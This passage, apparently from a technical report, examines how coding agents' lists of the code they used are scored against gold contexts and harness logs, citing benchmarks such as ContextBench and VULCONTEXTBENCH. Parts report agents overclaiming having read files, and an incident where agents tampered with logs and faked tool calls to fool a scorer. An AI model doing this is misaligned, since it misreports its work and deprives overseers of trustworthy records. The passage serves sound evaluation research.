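The researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed the duplicates. They favoured tasks that few agents had solved, or whose official fix changed many files or places far apart in the code. This left 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Six of the researchers and a group of experienced developers spent four months marking the code.

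1. An annotator starts from the patch that the project's developers accepted. From each changed place, the annotator traces the functions and classes that the code calls, the classes it inherits from, and the paths by which data reaches it. The annotator marks what the repair requires and leaves out the rest.
2. GPT-5 receives the marked code, with no access to the rest of the repository, and writes five patches. If at least one passes all the task's tests, the marked code counts as sufficient.
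3. A second annotator removes anything that looks redundant, and the two agree on a final version.

If all five patches fail, a new annotator marks the code from scratch and the test runs again. After two extra rounds, the three annotators merge their versions into one. The finished gold contexts average about 460 lines across four files.

The test with GPT-5 is useful, but a pass doesn't prove that the marked code was enough, because the official fixes are public and the model may have remembered something the annotator left out. A failure doesn't prove that code is missing either, because the researchers had picked hard tasks, so they kept contexts that failed in all three rounds. The paper doesn't give the number of these contexts, but it could be large, since GPT-5 solved only 47% of a 500-task subset when it had the whole repository and one attempt per task. The paper's step-by-step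 account mentions no new test after the second annotator's cuts, although according to an appendix, the trimmed code is still sufficient under the same kind of check.

Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the marked code is sufficient. The claim that each line is necessary depends on the annotators' judgment. *ContextBench* does not claim to have found the smallest set, and it warns against treating every extra line in an agent's list as a mistake.

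### Recall, precision and F1

Let *G* be the gold context and *D* the declared code, meaning the lines in the context report. *D* ∩ *G* is the set of lines in both, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of lines in it.

```
recall    = |D ∩ G| / |G|
precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Recall falls when the agent leaves out needed code, and precision falls when it lists code the patch didn't need. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. An agent that lists the entire repository gets a recall of 1, but its precision and F1 are close to 0.

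Suppose the gold context is 40 lines from one file, made up of a 24-line function and a 16-line function. The agent declares 60 lines from that file, made up of the same 24-line function and an unrelated 36-line function. The same formulas apply if the program counts files or blocks instead of lines, where a block is the definition of a function, class or similar unit.

| Level | Gold | Declared | Shared | Recall | Precision | F1 |
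|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Block | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Line | 40 | 60 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

This list is perfect at the file level, although it misses one of the two functions and most of its lines are irrelevant. An agent that finds the right file can still easily make such errors, because the relevant code is usually a small part of the file. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) marked the relevant lines in the files that agents had to find for several kinds of programming task. The median was 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file.

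### The scores from early 2026

On its 500-task subset, *ContextBench* ran five agents with GPT-5 and then mini-SWE-agent with three more models. Each pair of numbers below gives recall, then precision.

| Agent and model | File | Block | Line | Line F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.31 | 47% |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.32 | 0.38 | 45% |
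| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.21 | 49% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.47 / 0.20 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.23 | 51% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.34 | 53% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.53 | 0.31 | 36% |
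| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.33 | 40% |

The paper is unclear about whether these scores describe declared code or opened code (the lines that the log shows the harness displayed), but its formulas suggest declared code. One passage describes recording every region an agent inspects and comparing those regions with the gold context. The formulas, however, use separate symbols for the agent's final context and the code it inspected along the way. They also define drop, the share of the gold context an agent inspected that is missing from its final context. If the final context held everything the agent had inspected, drop would always be zero, but the paper reports substantial drops for all four models.

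The published ContextBench scores most likely measure the code each agent declared (or, for Agentless, the snippets its own steps selected), but the public software may score the code an agent opened instead. EuniAI's documentation defines the scored files as those the agent viewed, and the sample command in the ContextBench repository takes the record of a whole run as its input.

On that reading, the average list leaves out at least 39% of the needed lines. In six of the eight rows, more than 60% of the listed lines are outside the gold context. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have lower recall and higher precision than the other two models. They may have found less of the needed code, but a narrow reading of the instruction to list the code they "used" would produce the same pattern.

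Agentless's line F1 of 0.38 is probably not comparable with the other F1 scores in the table. The researchers calculate F1 for each task and then average the results, which normally gives a lower figure than calculating F1 from the average recall and precision. For GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, the first method gives 0.31 and the second gives 0.40. Agentless's score matches the second method exactly, so it seems to have been calculated that way. This makes Agentless look like the best agent at the line level, but when the second method is used for both, mini-SWE-agent is ahead by 0.40 to 0.38.

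*ContextBench* concludes that agents which cover more of the gold context tend to solve more tasks. The four models roughly fit this pattern, but the five agents do not. Mini-SWE-agent has the highest line recall of the five but solves fewer tasks than three of the others. The table can't show whether the pattern holds across agents, because it includes so few and their instructions for making the lists differed.

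### Needed code inferred from successful runs

A more direct test is to give an agent only the listed code and see whether it can repair the bug. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on lists that agents had made without writing a patch. Each of these agents received a bug report and a repository and returned up to five code regions, ranked by relevance. The benchmark covers 848 issues from 203 projects in ten programming languages.

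To identify the needed code, the researchers took at least two successful runs for each issue, by models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and kept the lines that every run had read. If one run read lines 40 to 80 of a file and another read lines 60 to 100, lines 60 to 80 remained. A language model then proposed additions from code that only some runs had read, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

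*SWE-Explore* tested five general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, all with GPT-5.4. On average, they named 64% to 68% of the files in its reference set but only 14% to 19% of the lines. These recall figures are far below those in *ContextBench*, but the two reference sets differ greatly. *SWE-Explore*'s averages 1,578 lines per issue, more than three times as many as *ContextBench*'s, and it records what successful agents read, whether or not they needed to.

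A bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how such a reference can pick up lines by accident. A function multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the product overflowed. The reference contains lines 850 to 870 of the file containing the function. Seven of the tested systems listed lines 787 to 859, apparently the whole function, so the last 11 lines of the reference probably lie past the function's end. Agents often read files in windows of fixed length, and two successful runs can read past the end of a function to the same line. An agent that listed exactly the faulty function would match only 10 of the reference's 21 lines.

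For the repair test, which used 150 issues, Zhang and colleagues blanked out everything in the repository except the listed regions and gave the result to a fixed repair agent.

| Source of the visible code | Issues repaired |
|---|---|
| The full reference | 59.7% |
| CoSIL, a system that searches a graph of the code | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.7% |
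| AweAgent | 41.3% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

The general-purpose agents' short lists therefore supported most of the repairs that the full reference did. This suggests that many of the reference's lines weren't needed, and that low line recall is a poor reason to reject a list.

Scores against the reference predicted repairs across all the methods. The best predictor was the share of listed lines that successful runs had read, with a correlation of 0.95. But much of that correlation comes from the difference between agents and crude searches. Among the five general-purpose agents, AweAgent tied for the highest score on this measure but had the lowest repair rate. Such a score can help distinguish useful lists from useless ones, but it is much less informative for comparing two reasonable lists.

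Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the reference the repair agent could see. On the easier issues, the repair rate stayed low when half or less of the needed regions were visible, and rose sharply as that share went from 50% to 75%. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once most of the needed code was visible. On the harder issues, what the agent could see made much less difference. Removing whole regions, as this experiment did, can remove the faulty function itself, which an agent's short list will usually include.

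On the easier issues, the agent did slightly better with no code than with a quarter of the needed code. The researchers suggest that with nothing to read, the model may rely on what it remembers of a well-known project. That possibility also weakens *ContextBench*'s sufficiency test, which would count a remembered fix as evidence that the marked code was enough.

*CodeGrep* (2026), a paper on a search tool for coding agents, instead penalises irrelevant files more than missing ones, because an agent can often find missing code with its own tools, while irrelevant code takes up space in the model's input. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view, because their repair agent could not look outside the list for missing code. A reviewer who has only the context report cannot look elsewhere either, so a missing function matters more to them than a few superfluous lines.

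Agents do not always make up for omissions, even when they can keep searching. In logs from 287 of Qin and Xie's tasks, published in July 2026, agents touched none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Those tasks included finding the tests related to a change and the source of a failure. The agents wrote no patches in that benchmark, so the figures do not show how many repairs would have failed because of the missed files.

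### How a gap can expose a faulty patch

A reviewer could use a list of this kind to notice that an agent had not read code its patch depended on. In the Prometheus run on the requests library's header bug, the agent had read two methods of the class `CaseInsensitiveDict` but not its constructor, the method that sets up a new object. Its patch called the constructor with input it could not handle, and 26 tests failed.

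A reviewer could find this weak point without running tests by looking up the definition of each function and class the patch newly calls and checking whether the list includes it. Here the constructor would be missing. The researchers found this gap in the agent's log, but an accurate context report would also leave out the constructor. Comparing only the files would not reveal the gap, because the constructor and the two methods the agent read are in the same class and file.

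A definition missing from the list is only a reason to look more closely. Programmers often call functions they have never read, and a model may know a library's code from its training data. The list for the one-command repair with `to_native_string` would also lack a definition, yet that patch would work.

Comparison with the gold context might not have caught the error. The developers' fix filters the empty values out of an existing dictionary and adds no call to the `CaseInsensitiveDict` constructor. An annotator who traced dependencies from that fix could reasonably have left out the constructor, even though Prometheus's patch needed it.

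In other cases, the problem is easy to see by comparing the list with the gold context. The Django issue on which Agentless failed involved error E028, which Django raises when two models use the same database table. Agentless retrieved ten files, including five about database models, but not `model_checks.py`, where the error originates and the developers made their change. Its list could be well formed and contain plausible database code, but comparing its files with those in the gold context would show that `model_checks.py` was missing.

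### Bugs with several valid fixes

Annotators derive the gold context from one accepted patch, but a bug may have several valid fixes that depend on different code. An agent with a correct but unusual fix would score lower on recall for omitting code its fix didn't need, and lower on precision for listing code that only its fix needed.

An agent's patch may pass the tests while changing different files, or a different amount of code, from the official patch. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examines 1,083 tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) counts successful repairs of the same security flaw as distinct if they modify different functions.

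In *RACE-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far successful patches depart from the official ones. They gave three agents 528 tasks that called for a new feature. They then removed each official patch's changes one file at a time, reran the tests, and counted a file's changes as necessary if a test failed. A language model judged whether each change to a function or method was necessary.

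Patches that passed all the tests covered about 95% of the necessary files but only 84% to 86% of the necessary functions and methods. Working patches therefore left out roughly 15% of the changes that the reference labelled necessary. The share may be smaller for bug fixes, which leave a programmer less freedom than new features do. The language model may also have mislabelled some functions. Still, an annotator who starts from different edits will trace different dependencies and so produce a different gold context.

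*ContextBench* answers the objection with a check on 82 tasks. For each one, the researchers collected two or three patches that passed the tests, derived a separate gold context from every patch, and compared the results by their Jaccard similarity:

```
similarity = |G1 ∩ G2| / |G1 ∪ G2|
```

The overlap between two contexts is the number of lines in both divided by the number of lines in at least one. The mean overlap was 0.95. For example, two 40-line contexts that share 39 lines have an overlap of 39 / 41, or about 0.95.

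That is strong agreement, but the researchers compared only semantically equivalent patches, which change the program's behaviour in the same way even though their text differs. This excludes some of the cases that prompted the objection, such as when one fix rejects a bad value where it enters the program and another tolerates it where it causes the error. The check also covered just 7% of the tasks, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them.

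Even equivalent patches can need different code. In the first requests example, the agent's own conversion and the developers' call to `to_native_string` behaved identically. Suppose an annotator marked 30 lines of `sessions.py` as needed for both patches, and also marked the 15 lines that define `to_native_string` as needed for the developers' patch. The similarity between the two contexts would be 30 / 45, or 0.67. The agent could list exactly the 30 lines its own patch needed and still get a recall of 0.67 against the developers' gold context.

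SWE-Explore's method keeps the code that several successful runs had in common, so it does not depend on one official patch. But if those runs fixed the bug in different places, the shared code may leave out code that individual fixes needed. The later additions can restore some of it, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other valid solutions may rely on different evidence than the runs they collected did.

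A low score is therefore weak evidence against a patch that passes its tests. It is more useful as a reason to check whether the agent missed something or found another solution. Over hundreds of tasks, unusual fixes will affect the average less, unless one agent produces them much more often than another.

### High scores without reading

A high score has a different weakness. The annotators trace the gold context from the developers' patch, and an agent can reconstruct its context report from its own patch in much the same way. If the two patches change the same place, the lists will overlap even if the agent never displayed that code.

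An agent that repaired line 428 of `sessions.py` without opening the file could still get high recall and precision by declaring the method around that line and the definition of `to_native_string`. An agent that had read both would get the same score for the same list. A high score shows that a reviewer who opens the declared lines will find good reasons for the change, but not that the agent opened them.

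## Code the agent opened and code it declared

The harness's log can show whether an agent opened the lines it declared. But the log contains commands and their output, so a program first has to work out which parts of which files the agent received. If the program gets this wrong, the check can reject declared lines that the agent did open or accept ones it never opened.

### Rebuilding opened code from a log

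The software for *ContextBench* starts from the commands. For runs in mini-SWE-agent, EuniAI lists five forms that the software recognises. Applied to the 671-line file from the requests example, they would give these lines:

```
cat requests/sessions.py                           1-671
head -100 requests/sessions.py                     1-100
sed -n '413,512p' requests/sessions.py             413-512
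nl -ba requests/sessions.py | sed -n '413,512p'    413-512
grep -n builtin_str requests/sessions.py           16, 428
```

A search command contains no line numbers, so the program has to take them from the output. Getting them is easier with SWE-agent's viewer command, which accepts a line range. The program then merges the ranges from all steps into one set, called the opened code.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead compared the tools' output with the files. They asked agents from several companies, working with different tools, to review folders of documents or code. Their program finds every line that occurs in only one file of the folder. If even one of these lines appears in a tool's output, the agent received it, whichever command printed it, and the file counts as touched. A file name alone is not enough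 for the file to count.

This works well for whole files but less well for line ranges, because lines such as `else:` and `return None` occur in many files, and matching one doesn't show where it came from. A careful reconstruction would use the command to locate a range and the output to confirm that the agent received those lines.

### Where the reconstruction goes wrong

Search output is hard to classify. The command `grep -A 20` prints 20 lines after each match, as much as a viewer might, while a search of the whole repository may print a single line from each of fifty files. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched in both cases, a rule they call deliberately lenient. A program that skips searches would instead count too little. In the requests run, it would miss that the agent first saw line 428 in its search results.

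Agents can also display code without any of the five commands. A one-line Python script can print a whole file. A failing test often prints the source lines where the error occurred. After an edit, `git diff` prints the changed lines and usually three more on either side. Matching the output against the files would find all of these, but the program should also record when each line first appeared, because an agent that edits a file without reading it first and then runs `git diff` sees the surrounding code only after changing it.

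Some output never reaches the model in full. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnosed faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Its harness cut long results at a fixed length, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results over 720 runs. In the shortened results, one item near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls, and another near the end in 4.7%.

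Sehgal and colleagues' agent was not a coding agent, but their harness's 6,000-character limit on output would also cut off the bottom of a long source file. Under that limit, `cat requests/sessions.py` might return about 150 lines, while a program that reads only the command would record all 671 as opened. Checking the output helps only if the log holds the text that the model received. Their transcripts stored both the full result and the shortened one, so a program could easily check the wrong copy.

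Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are further model instances that keep their own logs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of the 100 runs in Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The researchers merged the sub-agents' logs into the main one, because files that only a sub-agent had read would otherwise have looked unopened. But the main model writes the context report, and it may have seen only a sub-agent's summary of some code that the merged log counts as opened.

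A command may also open a file without giving a line range. According to EuniAI, the software for SWE-agent skips such views. If an agent opens a whole short file this way and then declares ten lines of it, all ten will look unopened.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of rules in a repository changes what coding agents do, and found that the logs gave too high a count of file reads for one agent and too low a count for another. For OpenAI's Codex CLI, the program that parsed the logs marked the rules file as read in every step, including 36 steps in which the file did not exist. Claude Code loads the file into the model's input without a tool call. Its log showed an explicit read in only 23 of 60 steps, although the model had the text in all of them. Dhuri therefore reported neither figure as a rate of reading.

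The 36 steps without a file exposed the fault because the right answer for them was known. Researchers who compare lists with logs could plan a similar check of the program, using a few logs in which the agent certainly opened a file and a few in which it could not have.

Even with a perfect reconstruction, a missing read proves only that the agent did not read the code. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote tests for the library minisketch. The complete list of its commands includes no reads of eight implementation files. The paper concludes that the agent did not inspect these files, but it does not conclude that they went untested, because a test of a public function also runs the code that function calls.

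### Two opposite mismatches

Let *O* be the opened code, *D* the declared code and *G* the gold context, the code that annotators judged necessary. An agent can open lines and leave them out of its list, or it can list lines that it never opened. *ContextBench* measures omissions with a figure called drop, which considers only gold lines. The share of declared lines that the agent never opened can be called the unopened share. With *D* \ *O* for the lines in *D* that are not in *O*, the formulas are:

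```
drop           = 1 - |D ∩ G| / |O ∩ G|
unopened share = |D \ O| / |D|
```

In the earlier example with 40 gold lines, the agent declared 60 lines, 24 in a needed function and 36 in an unrelated one. It left out a second needed function of 16 lines. Suppose the log shows that the agent's viewer stopped before the end of each declared function.

| Code | Lines | Gold | Opened | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
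| First needed function, start | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First needed function, end | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second needed function | 16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrelated function, start | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated function, end | 11 | No | No | Yes |

The agent never opened 15 of its 60 declared lines, so the unopened share is 0.25. It opened 36 gold lines and declared 24 gold lines, which gives a drop of 1 − 24/36, or 0.33.

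However, the agent had not opened 4 of those 24 lines. It opened 36 gold lines, declared 20 of them and left out 16, an omission rate of 16/36, or 0.44. The published formula gives a lower figure because it counts every declared gold line as retained, even if the agent never opened it. Each gold line that the agent declares without opening therefore cancels out one that it opened and left out.

The effect can be much larger. If an agent opened 20 gold lines and declared all 40, its drop would be 1 − 40/20, or −1, and one such run would lower the model's average. If the agent opened no gold lines, as in the one-command repair of the requests library, the formula would divide by zero. *ContextBench* gives no rule for either case.

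Counting only declared lines that the agent had opened would solve the first problem. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate long-running computer intrusions, does this for evidence. Its "citation retention" is calculated over the attacker's actions for which the agent had acquired evidence, and is the share for which the agent's citations still included sufficient evidence. The benchmark also separates evidence the agent never acquired from evidence it acquired but didn't cite. For GPT-6-Astra, these were 20.0% and 22.4% of the cases the benchmark counted.

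### The drop in ContextBench

*ContextBench* reports the drop for four models in mini-SWE-agent. For a single task, the drop equals 1 − (recall of the declared code / recall of the opened code). The last column below gives the resulting estimate of how much of the gold context each model opened.

| Model | Drop | Line recall of the list | Estimated recall of opened code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
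| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.435 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The estimates are rough, because they apply a formula for single tasks to averages, and the paper does not specify whether its drop figures count lines, blocks or files. They still suggest that the two models with low recall differ. Devstral 2 seems to have opened about as much of the needed code as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but declared less of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have opened and declared less.

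The paper also concludes that agents found needed code but failed to use it in their patches, and that this probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 solved fewer tasks. This is doubtful because the harness requests the list after the agent has finished its patch, so leaving a function off the list cannot have made the patch worse. A model that had lost track of the function might write a bad patch and a short list, but so might a model that wrote a bad patch for another reason and took "used" in the narrow sense.

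### Seven models looking for vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues found much larger gaps with *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, published in September 2026. The agents judged whether a commit (a recorded change to a repository) introduced a security vulnerability, and declared the code they based their verdict on.

The researchers checked 307 candidate commits against each repository's history and kept the 111 that had introduced a publicly catalogued vulnerability with a known fix. They excluded commits that only moved or reformatted faulty code, and commits after which an attacker still could not reach the weakness. The 111 commits come from 83 repositories in five programming languages.

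Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, then proposed gold context for each case. Unlike the agents in the later evaluation, they knew what the vulnerability was and how the developers had fixed it. An annotator reviewed every proposed block and wrote the final version. The result has 464 blocks that average 29 lines.

To test whether the gold context was sufficient to identify the vulnerability, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 either the commit alone or the commit and the gold context. The model could not see the rest of the repository, the fix or the public description of the vulnerability. It succeeded in 27.0% of attempts with the commit alone and in 75.1% with the gold context added.

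*ContextBench*'s sufficiency test has no comparison of this kind. Here the 27.0% is how often the model could work out or remember the answer without the gold context. The test supports the gold context for the collection as a whole, but it does not show that every case has all the code it needs, because the model still failed in a quarter of attempts.

Seven models then worked on all 111 cases in mini-SWE-agent with the same prompt. The researchers used the logs to recover the code each model opened, and compared the opened code and the declared code with the gold context. For each model, the table gives the share of lines in gold blocks that the model opened, the share it declared, the drop that these averages imply, and the share of correct verdicts.

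| Model | Opened | Declared | Implied drop | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.731 | 0.362 | 0.50 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.808 | 0.336 | 0.58 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.924 | 0.355 | 0.62 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.907 | 0.323 | 0.64 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.814 | 0.136 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.863 | 0.129 | 0.85 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.761 | 0.089 | 0.88 | 17% |

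Every model opened most of the needed code but declared less than two-fifths of it. GPT-5.5 opened the least and declared the most, so opening more code did not lead to declaring more.

Li and colleagues state that the models declared between 12% and 50% of the gold lines they had opened. Those figures match the declared recall divided by the opened recall, so they probably have the same weakness as *ContextBench*'s formula, which also counts gold lines that a model declared without opening. The ranking may also slightly favour GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, because those models proposed the candidates for the gold context. They came first and second on the combined score for declared blocks, though by small margins.

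The implied drops here range from 0.50 to 0.88, compared with 0.18 to 0.44 in *ContextBench*. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap is larger for security work. They may be right, but the models and prompts also differed. They asked for necessary code, while *ContextBench*, in its mini-SWE-agent template, asked for code that the agent had "used" and "examined", which encourages a longer list.

### Selection, poor recognition or an incomplete account

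Leaving some opened code off the list is sensible, because an agent has to open code before it can tell whether the code matters. On average, 79% to 91% of what these models opened lay outside the gold blocks. Their lists were more selective. Gold code made up 16% of the lines GPT-5.5 opened and 48% of the lines it declared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 15% and 70%.

The unit of measurement also makes careful selection look like omission. Gold blocks are mostly whole functions, so an agent that cites the five decisive lines of a 29-line function gets credit for only 17% of it. GPT-5.5 declared 80% of the gold files, close to the 87% it opened, so it mostly left out code within files it cited. All seven models also declared a larger share of the lines that the later fix changed than of the gold blocks in general, so they tended to keep the code central to the problem and leave out the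 code around it.

Selection does not explain everything, though. Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 88% of the lines that the fixes changed but declared only 18% of them, and those are the lines a reader would most want to see. Across the seven models, the lists covered 62% of the blocks that created the weakness but only 24% of the dependencies, meaning the definitions and settings elsewhere that the commit relied on. The commit shows an agent where many of the blocks are, but to cite a dependency, the agent has to understand why the change is dangerous. Leaving out dependencies is a poor choice because they are the code that a reader who has only the commit is least likely to find alone.

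Wrong verdicts probably also account for some of the omissions. An agent that considers a commit harmless has no vulnerability to document, and Llama 4 Maverick gave the correct verdict in only 17% of cases. Li and colleagues do not separate the lists behind correct verdicts from the others, so the size of this effect is unknown. A short list can still accompany a correct verdict, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 75% of cases while declaring 14% of the gold lines.

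An agent may also have relied on a function and failed to report it. Comparing the list with the log cannot detect this, because the function appears as opened and undeclared whether or not the agent relied on it. To find out, a researcher would have to alter or hide the function and see whether the agent's answer changes.

### Lines declared without being opened

Neither *ContextBench* nor Li and colleagues report what share of the listed code the agents never opened, although both had the lists and the logs. The omission is more surprising in Li and colleagues' study because they instructed agents to cite only code they had inspected, and could have counted every unopened line in a list as a violation.

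Smyth and colleagues come closer to this measure with their file reviews. In 409 of 1,140 runs, the agent claimed to have read files in full when it had received no recognisable line from at least one of them. This figure counts runs with false claims about whole files, made in free text after a request to review everything, so it cannot be converted into a share of declared lines in lists that accompany patches.

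Even if researchers had such a figure, they would need to know why the agent listed lines it had not opened. In the 40-line example, all 15 belong to functions that the agent had mostly read. It may have seen where each function began, assumed where it ended and rounded up. A list with 15 lines from a file that the agent never opened would have the same unopened share of 0.25, but would be much stronger evidence of invention. Reporting lines from unopened files separately would help distinguish the two cases.

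An honest list can also appear to include unopened lines because an edit changed the line numbers. In the earlier example, an edit moved a 51-line function down by 12 lines. Suppose the agent first read the function after that edit but declared its original line numbers. A program that compared the numbers without converting them would count 12 of the 51 declared lines (a share of 0.24) as unopened, although the agent read the whole function.

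Errors in rebuilding the log affect the measure just as directly. The program that marked a missing rules file as read in every step would give an unopened share of zero to a list naming that file. A program that skips views without line ranges would count code the agent had read as unopened. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the unopened lines by hand before attributing them to the agent.

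### What the list adds to a log

A developer who already has a log of what an agent opened might reasonably skip the list. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of records of agents' work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources for a link in such a record. The software that runs the agent (the harness) may record the link directly, a person or model may infer it afterwards, or the agent may declare it. They call declared links the weakest. For example, the harness records that it displayed lines 413 to 512, an annotator infers that the patch needed line 428, and the agent declares that it used all of these lines.

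A declaration is therefore a poor substitute for the log as a record of what the agent read, but it adds the agent's own selection of the code behind its patch. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about one in six of the lines GPT-5.5 opened was gold context, compared with almost one in two of the lines it listed. A reviewer who read only the list would read much less, but would also miss about half of the gold lines the model had opened.

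A program would have difficulty making that selection from the log alone. It couldn't identify the important lines by checking which ones the agent reread, because rereading is too common. In *ContextBench*, between 49% and 71% of the code displayed at an average step had appeared earlier in the run. A program could instead pick out the opened definitions of functions that the patch calls, but it would miss code that the agent imitated or ruled out, which the agent's list might include.

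The log can also show what a context report has no place for, such as code that the agent found but did not read. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes summaries for reviewers that include search results the agent never opened and files it read but did not change. For each function or other named item that the agent edited, the summary would also show whether the agent searched for the places that use it and how many of those it opened. In the Django time zone example, the agent listed the folders for SQLite and Oracle but looked inside neither. A summary that also covered directory listings would point a reviewer to the missing repairs.

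### Linking each claim to a step in the log

Every item in Estes and colleagues' summaries must cite the log step it came from. A program extracts most of the items with fixed rules, and anything taken from the agent's reasoning is labeled as the agent's explanation. A second program checks that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, command or path.

A context report could use the same method with one more line per entry. For the requests example, where the agent displayed the code around the bug in its fourth step, the entry would be:

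```
File: /testbed/requests/sessions.py
Lines: 413-512
Step: 4
```

The harness could look up the output of step 4 and reject the entry if those lines were missing. This would catch invented entries before submission and establish which version of the file the line numbers refer to, because the log records what the file contained at that step. The harness should also require the step to come before the edit. Otherwise an agent could write its patch first, open the code it wanted to cite afterward, and still pass the check.

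Estes and colleagues' program confirms only that the quoted text is in the log, not that the agent's claim follows from it. For example, an entry could cite step 4 correctly but give a false reason for the change. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for citations in general, since a source can be real and relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it.

Estes and colleagues published their proposal in November 2026 and have not yet tested it with reviewers. They plan to give three groups of reviewers the changes alone, the raw log or the extracted summary, and to measure mainly how often each group approves an incorrect change. Agents can now produce long logs and descriptions with almost no effort, so a summary that reassures reviewers without helping them reject bad patches could do harm.

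All these checks assume that the agent cannot alter the log. Wang and colleagues found no mention of digital signatures or other protection against later changes in the descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

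## Whether the listed code shaped the patch

Even a complete log that nobody has tampered with does not show whether the code an agent read had any effect on its patch. Someone who has checked a context report against the log and the repository may still be tempted to reason as follows:

1. The agent listed region R.
2. The log shows that the agent opened R before it made its edit.
3. R supports the patch, since a programmer who reads R can see why the change is right.
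4. So the agent wrote the patch because of R.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. Suppose R is the definition of `to_native_string`, the helper function that the developers of the requests library used in their repair. Agent A's model learned this repair in training and can produce the line `method = to_native_string(method)` from the bug report alone. Agent A opens the definition anyway, makes the change and lists the definition. Agent B has never seen the repair. It searches the repository for a function that converts binary values to text, reads the definition of `to_native_string` and calls the function.

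Both agents can leave the same list, log and patch. But if the harness had hidden the definition, Agent A would have written the same line, while Agent B would have had to write its own conversion. Only Agent B's patch relies on the definition, meaning that the patch would probably have differed if the definition had been different or hidden.

The first three statements still give the conclusion some support. If R never reached the model, reading it cannot have shaped the patch, so a log can refute the conclusion but not prove it. The strength of the argument depends on how often agents have another source for their patches.

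### Fixes from memory

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked for the path of the faulty file. On SWE-bench Verified, the best model, OpenAI's o3, named a file from the official fix in 76% of tasks. It still reached 70% on tasks where the bug report did not mention the path.

A correct path doesn't prove that the model remembers the fix. Anyone who knows scikit-learn could guess that a report about `RidgeClassifierCV` involves the code for ridge regression. The researchers therefore compared different sets of tasks. All ten models did worse on a set of mostly newer issues from the same projects than on the benchmark. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, the highest score was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart appears to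 show 56%. General knowledge of popular Python projects should have helped about equally on all these sets, so the gap suggests that the models had seen the benchmark's bugs before.

In a more direct test, Liang and colleagues showed eight models only the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. A changed passage can be a single line, which a model might guess without having seen it, so these figures are probably somewhat too high as estimates of memorization.

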